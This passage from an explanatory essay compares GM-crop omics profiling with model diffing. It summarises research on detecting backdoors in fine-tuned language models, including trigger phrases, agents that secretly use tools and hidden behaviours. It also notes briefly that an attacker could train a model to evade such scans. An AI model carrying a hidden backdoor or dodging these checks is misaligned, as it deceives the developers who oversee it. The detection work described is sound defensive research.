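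Supporters of profiling reply that an assessor can only test for harms that somebody has thought of. They see profiling as a source of new hypotheses, which targeted experiments can then test. Some also argue that developers' financial interests can influence which compounds a targeted test measures.

Their best example is a GM soybean in which 78 proteins differed from those in the conventional variety. Of these, 43 shared at least 35% of their sequence with known allergens, and the usual targeted tests would not have measured them. This justifies a closer look, but 35% similarity is far from proof that a protein causes allergies, and soybeans contain known allergens even without modification. To judge the result, we would need to know how many of the unchanged proteins pass the same threshold, and whether the 43 had become more or less abundant.

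Whether a difference counts as significant can depend on the reference data. Budnick and colleagues describe data that Monsanto gave EFSA on another comparison of GM and conventional soybeans. The differences were significant against a narrow set of reference data, but not when the comparison included a larger set of published results. A wide reference range makes false alarms less likely, but it can also hide a real effect of the modification if it includes plants grown in unusual conditions.

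Ladics and colleagues point out that, as of 2015, no regulator had refused to approve a GM crop because of an unintended effect. They attribute this partly to developers discarding more than 99% of their candidate plants before applying for approval. The record is consistent with safe crops, but also with required tests that are poor at finding problems, so we can't tell from it whether profiling would add anything.

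The two sides have more in common than the dispute suggests. The same paper by Ladics and colleagues includes a proposal to compare a new plant's profile with those of varieties already accepted as safe. Only a plant outside their range would need further assessment, and it would not be assumed to be dangerous.

### What regulators require

In 2016, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed a similar system for all new varieties, GM or conventional. If a profile showed no differences from existing varieties, or only differences that experts understood and expected to be harmless, the variety could go on sale without a formal safety assessment. If a difference might affect health or the environment, or if nobody could interpret it, the variety would need further testing.

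The amount of further testing would depend largely on that last category. Mesnage and colleagues could not find a description for over 40% of the proteins that differed in NK603. If that is typical, many conventional varieties would also need further testing. The United States receives about 500 applications a year to protect new plant varieties, mostly for conventional crops that now face few regulatory costs before sale. Including all of them would add a considerable burden.

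Budnick and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that nobody had begun to implement such a tiered system. But regulators have asked for omics data in particular cases. In 2016, the US Environmental Protection Agency recommended profiles of transcripts, proteins, metabolites and chemical marks on DNA for SmartStax Pro, an RNAi maize. It advised comparing the maize over several generations with conventional lines and with a GM version that lacked the RNAi component. The comparison with the GM version would help separate the effects of RNAi from those of the other inserted genes.

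NK603 came up for review again when Bayer, which had bought Monsanto, applied to renew the crop's authorisation for food and animal feed in the European Union. EFSA (2025) adopted its scientific opinion on 22 May. Bayer's evidence included environmental monitoring reports from the years since NK603 went on the market.

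## How far does the comparison with biology hold?

A plant breeder with a new GM line and a developer with a newly fine-tuned model have much the same problem. Each changed one thing on purpose, can measure thousands of others, and has to decide which differences matter. The similarity doesn't make a layer profile the model's version of multi-omics, because "layer" means something different in each field.

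### Two meanings of "layer"

Biologists use "layers" or "levels" to mean different kinds of molecule, such as transcripts and proteins, which they measure by different methods. A transformer's layers are successive steps of one computation. The activations after layer 5 and layer 20 are vectors of the same width, and the later vector is the earlier one plus whatever layers 6 through 20 added. A 32-layer profile is therefore closer to 32 readings of one kind of molecule, taken at successive stages of a process, than to readings of 32 different kinds.

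Agreement between layers of a model may deserve less weight than agreement between biological measurements. A crop's proteins and metabolites are measured with instruments that have different errors, so a shared error is a less likely explanation if both indicate a disturbed energy metabolism. But if two models differ at layer 19 and again at layer 20, the later difference may just be the earlier one carried forward.

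### Weights, activations and outputs

The biological levels match better with a model's weights, activations and outputs. Several researchers have used parts of this mapping, but there does not seem to be a published comparison of multi-omics with model diffing, so the table is an original attempt.

| In a plant | In a model | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Weights | Breeders insert a gene at one or a few places, while fine-tuning can change every weight slightly |
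| Transcripts and proteins | Activations | A transcript matches the gene it came from, while an activation mixes the effects of many weights |
| Visible traits, such as yield | Outputs | Each token a model writes becomes part of its next input |
| Growing conditions | The text the model reads | A developer can repeat a text exactly |

Activations and RNA transcripts both depend on context. *A Survey of Scientific Large Language Models* (2025) describes gene expression as dynamic and context-specific, and each activation exists only for one token in one text. The choice of text therefore matters as much when examining a model as the choice of tissue does when examining a potato.

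The mismatch in the second row matters most for finding side effects. Biologists can trace an unexpected transcript to its gene because the sequences match, but an unexpected activation is a sum of contributions from every earlier layer, and nothing in the vector identifies the weights responsible.

Models also have fewer levels to profile than cells do. Cells control transcripts and proteins separately, so a biologist learns more from profiling both than from profiling either alone. A model has no separate level between its weights and its activations that a researcher could profile, and it has no obvious counterpart to metabolites.

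Some modifications fit the comparison better than others. A ROME edit is roughly like inserting a gene, since it changes one known matrix. Steering is more like changing how active existing genes are. Comparing weights misses steering, just as sequencing a plant's DNA would miss a change in gene activity.

Which part of a model counts as the genome also depends on what gets inherited. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), the genome is at first a string of text, and each generation rebuilds its weights from that string by training. In a later experiment, a program copies the weights with small mutations, so the weights are the genome and the text they produce is the phenotype, the set of visible traits. For fine-tuning, the weights are the natural choice of genome because one developer passes them on to the next.

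Models and organisms are probably most alike in how widely a small change can spread. *From genotypes to organisms* (2020), a review in evolutionary biology, discusses network weights alongside the relation between genes and traits. It describes a hypothesis in which genes interact so closely that each affects many traits and each trait depends on many genes. Overlapping features give a model a similar property. Side effects are therefore to be expected in both cases, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find a particular one.

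### What published comparisons claim

*Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a medical discipline for AI models, with weights in the role of DNA. Jeong, who trained as a physician, argues that doctors and developers both have to judge a complex system whose inner state they can't see directly, and that medicine has the most experience of doing so. Jeong does not claim that models are alive.

The paper's working tool, Neural MRI, has five scan modes named after types of brain scan. T1 lists the model's architecture, and T2 summarises its weights. The fMRI mode records activations on a prompt, and DTI corrupts activations one location at a time to see which affect the output. FLAIR looks for anomalies, such as neighbouring layers that produce nearly identical vectors. Jeong acknowledges that existing tools can produce the same data. Neural MRI adds a fixed order for the scans and a report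 in the style of a radiologist's.

In one case study, Jeong looked for side effects of instruction tuning by comparing three small models with their tuned versions. Jeong switched off, doubled or averaged out single components while each model completed "The capital of France is". The original Gemma-2-2B kept the same most likely next token in all 30 tests, while the tuned version changed its token in 8 of 24. Tuning seemed to help Llama-3.2-3B, where changes fell from 4 in 24 tests to 2. Jeong compares the Gemma result to an injury caused by medical treatment.

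One prompt is weak evidence for that conclusion. The tuned Gemma predicted "Paris" with a probability of only 20%, so a small change could make another token more likely, and the original model predicted a different word ("a"). Jeong also claims that scans of the original models can predict what tuning will do to them. But each of the three pairs of models showed a different pattern, so there is nothing to test such a prediction on.

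The "neural genomics" proposal relies much more on metaphor. *nDNA Lens*, a project website, calls fine-tuning neural plasticity, merging two models asymmetric fusion, and pruning chromosomal deletion. The method itself measures three things at each layer: how sharply the path of the activations bends, how far they move, and how strongly a change in them would affect the probability of an answer.

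The project applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer over another, to versions of Llama adapted to different regions of the world. *nDNA Lens* reports that DPO shifted activations along nearly a single direction and changed the African, Asian and Chinese versions more than the European and North American ones. A larger effect on some cultures than on others would be an important side effect. But the site presents this in plots and descriptions with hardly any numbers, so readers can't tell whether the differences are larger than those between two training runs on the same data.

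The site also compares DPO with a form of CRISPR that turns genes up or down without cutting the DNA, pruning with the form that cuts, and the side effects of safety training with off-target effects. The analogy is only partly right, because DPO changes the weights. If the weights are the genome, DPO edits it, and activation steering is a better match for the form of CRISPR that doesn't change the DNA. The site draws some testable predictions from the analogy. One, which researchers could test without reference to genes, is that after DPO the activations should travel a shorter path on unsafe prompts and about the same path on harmless ones.

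*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) makes a more modest comparison. Cells, genes and brains must once have looked hopelessly complicated too, but biologists built whole sciences around them. This is a reason to keep trying to interpret models, though it doesn't favour any particular method.

### A reference range for models

Jeong's more useful point is that model research, unlike medicine, lacks a definition of normal. In a simulated survival game, Jeong could show that one model was more reactive than another, but not that either was unusual. The scans had the same problem. Gemma's activity is spread over all its layers, while Llama's is concentrated in the first two MLPs, so each looks abnormal if the other is the standard. Jeong recommends comparing a model with its own earlier state or with a well-defined group of models from the same family.

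Crop scientists do both when they profile a GM line beside its parent and beside other varieties. For a model, the other varieties would be harmless modifications of the same original. A developer could fine-tune the original model, say, twenty times on harmless data, take the same measurement on each result, and ask whether the new model falls outside their spread. If s is the new model's measurement, s̄ the average of the n harmless ones and σ their standard deviation, the comparison is

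t = (s − s̄) / (σ √(1 + 1/n))

The square root allows for the uncertainty in the average. Suppose that twenty harmless fine-tunes raised the activity of a refusal feature by 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and that the new model raised it by 0.17. Then t is 3.4, and if the harmless values follow a bell curve, another harmless fine-tune would differ from the average by at least this much, in either direction, about 0.3% of the time. The feature rose in all twenty harmless models too, so a developer who measured only the new model could not tell whether its rise was unusual.

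A simpler rule is to raise an alarm if the new model's value is higher than all twenty others. If the new model is another harmless fine-tune, this happens with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. But a 32-layer profile gives the rule 32 chances to raise a false alarm. If the layers were independent, a harmless model would trigger an alarm at one or more of them 79% of the time. Neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the true figure is lower, but it's still too high. The developer can avoid the problem by reducing each profile to one number, such as its largest standardised difference, and calculating it the same way for all 21 models.

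The twenty models must come from separate training runs. Running one harmless model on twenty times as much text would be like measuring the same maize harvest again. Separate runs are feasible for small fine-tunes. Twenty runs as short as the panda training would take 14 hours on one graphics processor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) comes close to this design but measures weights instead of activations. The aim is to find a backdoor's trigger phrase without running the suspect model. Khilar subtracts the original model's weights from the suspect's and scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it. The raw scores are of little use because they mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated harmless fine-tunes produced much the same token ranking, with a correlation of 0.78.

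Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's score lies above its average in a few harmless fine-tunes; five are enough. The method found nothing until this step was added. The top-ranked token then belonged to the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

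This is good evidence for reference ranges, since the same measurement worked only with one. The method's false alarm rate is less clear. At first it flagged two of six harmless models that had different training settings. Adjusting for the overall size of each update reduced this to none of six, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The models had fewer than 400 million weights, and the task was artificial. An attacker who knows the method can also train a model to evade it. Nor does the score show what causes the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values.

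Other researchers have used smaller or different reference sets. *SilentCall* (2026), a paper on backdoors that make AI agents secretly use tools, recommends training one harmless model with the same recipe as the suspect model and comparing the two on their weights and on about 500 neutral prompts. A single reference can show that the suspect changed more than one harmless model did, but not how much harmless models differ from one another.

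In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) use ordinary prompts as their baseline. They train a clean model to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 of these prompts, then look for new prompts on which the copy fails. The copy should fail most where the hidden behaviour appears, because its training did not include that behaviour. In one model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, triggering prompts scored 204 standard deviations above a group of ordinary prompts, and related prompts without the trigger scored 3.7 above. The method can show which prompts are unusual for one model, but not whether that model is unusual among fine-tunes, just as comparing a plant's leaves with its roots would not show whether the plant is unusual among varieties.

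A simpler baseline in *Watch the Weights* (2025) flags any prompt on which the activation difference is larger than on 98% of 5,000 ordinary prompts, so by design it flags about 2% of ordinary prompts. It also has trouble distinguishing intended changes from unintended ones. The largest activation changes came from poisoned training in some of the tested models and from safety training in others.

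### Which fine-tunes belong in the range?

Training on harmless data can still make a model harmful, as Springer and colleagues showed with maths problems. If a developer put a model like theirs in the reference set, lost refusals would fall within the normal range. Every model in the set therefore needs its own behavioural tests.

The reference models should also resemble the new one in the amount of data, the learning rate and the number of training steps. Otherwise the new model may fall outside their range only because it trained for longer. But including a few models trained at very high learning rates would widen the range so much that almost any ordinary fine-tune would look normal, just as the comparison between rice subspecies made GM rice look normal.

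Even a well-chosen range detects only unusual changes. It would miss a harmful change that nearly all fine-tunes share, and it could flag a harmless change of style.

### Correcting for many tests

The refusal feature in the earlier example had a 0.3% probability of moving that far by chance. That is convincing evidence if the developer chose the feature in advance. But if the developer searched a dictionary of 100,000 features, about the size of MNEME's, around 300 would move that far even in an ordinary harmless fine-tune. At the usual 5% significance level, there would be about 5,000 false alarms.

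The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100,000 features, a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing unusual happened) must be below 0.0000005 to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5% but discards most moderate changes. Someone listing features to investigate can usually tolerate a few false alarms, as long as they don't dominate the list.

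Omics researchers often use a procedure that Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, which limits the expected share of false alarms on the list. Pope and colleagues' correction for the number of hypotheses dealt with the same problem in model outputs. To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to m tests and keep the share at or below q:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
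2. Give the p-value at rank k the limit q × k/m.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is at or below its limit.
4. Accept that result and every result ranked above it in the list.

The table works through ten invented p-values with q = 0.05.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit (0.05 × k/10) | At or below the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
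| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.450 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no |

The highest rank that passes is 5, so the procedure counts the first five results as significant. Seven would have counted without a correction, and only the two at or below 0.005 would have counted with a Bonferroni correction.

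The third result counts even though it is above its own limit, because the procedure limits the share of false alarms in the whole list. If all ten features were unchanged, a cut-off of 0.022 would let through 10 × 0.022 = 0.22 false alarms on average. The list has five results, so false alarms should make up at most about 4% of it. With a cut-off of 0.041, the same calculation gives 0.41 out of seven, or 6%, which is too high.

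The benefit is much greater with a full dictionary. Suppose 200 of 100,000 features changed, and all 200 have tiny p-values. A plain 5% test would return about 5,190 features, of which only 4% changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would return about 210, of which 95% changed.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive correlation. Features are often correlated. For example, features for doctors, hospitals and medicines tend to be active on the same text. A stricter version covers every kind of dependence by dividing q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. For 100,000 features that sum is about 12, so the developer would have to set q to 0.4% instead of 5%.

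A more serious difficulty is choosing what the p-values should test. Fine-tuning changes nearly every activation a little, so if a developer compared each feature's activity in the original and modified models over enough text, almost every feature would show a significant difference. No correction for multiple comparisons would remove these results, because the differences are real. It makes more sense to test whether a feature changed more than it does in harmless fine-tunes, which requires the reference range.

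Twenty reference models are too few to test each feature without further assumptions. If the developer only counts how many of the twenty the new model exceeds, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, and more than 95,000 of the 100,000 features would have to reach it before the procedure accepted any of them. Assuming a bell curve gives smaller p-values, but they depend on the curve's extreme ends, about which twenty models provide almost no information. Developers can instead test a small number of features chosen in advance, or use the ranking only to decide what to check next. Khilar takes the second approach, in which the auditor confirms the top-ranked token by trying likely phrases.

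### What is easier with models

Developers can record every activation at every layer for as many texts as they like, while biologists have to choose a tissue and destroy a sample of it. Developers can also give the original and modified models exactly the same text, whereas no two plots of maize have exactly the same soil. Running a model on the same text again gives the same activations, apart from small rounding differences that can arise on different hardware. Most of the randomness comes from training, where a different random seed produces a slightly different model.

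Causal experiments are also much faster and easier to run on neural networks than on organisms. To find out what a gene does, a biologist may have to silence it and grow another generation of plants. Neural MRI uses temporary hooks, which are pieces of code that change an activation during a single run without changing the weights, so researchers can test thousands of components and undo each change immediately. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that evolved nervous systems and engineered networks differ greatly, but argues that researchers intervene on both for the same reason, to learn which parts produce which abilities.

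Null results still need careful interpretation in both fields. None of Jeong's 30 changes to the original Gemma altered the model's prediction, possibly because other components can take over rather than because the changed ones did nothing.

### What is easier with plants

Biologists can identify many of the things they measure. Myo-inositol is the same compound in every plant and laboratory, so researchers could compare the NK603 result with an earlier study's. Findings from different dictionaries can't be matched by feature number, because a number identifies a feature only within its own dictionary.

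Biologists know many of the pathways that connect compounds such as cadaverine, so they could recognise the extra cadaverine in NK603 maize as a possible sign of bacteria. Their databases are far from complete, and many proteins in the same maize were uncharacterised. But for most features in a language model, there is no comparable body of knowledge about what produces them or what they affect. A developer who finds that a feature for spiritual content has become more active, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6, has little to consult when judging whether the change matters.

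Crop scientists can choose reference varieties that people have eaten for decades, such as Shanyou 63 rice. Language models rarely have such a long record of use, because developers often replace them within a year or two, and most fine-tuned versions have few users. A developer who calls twenty fine-tunes harmless is relying mainly on behavioural tests, so a reference range built from those models may include the same kinds of side effect that the tests miss.
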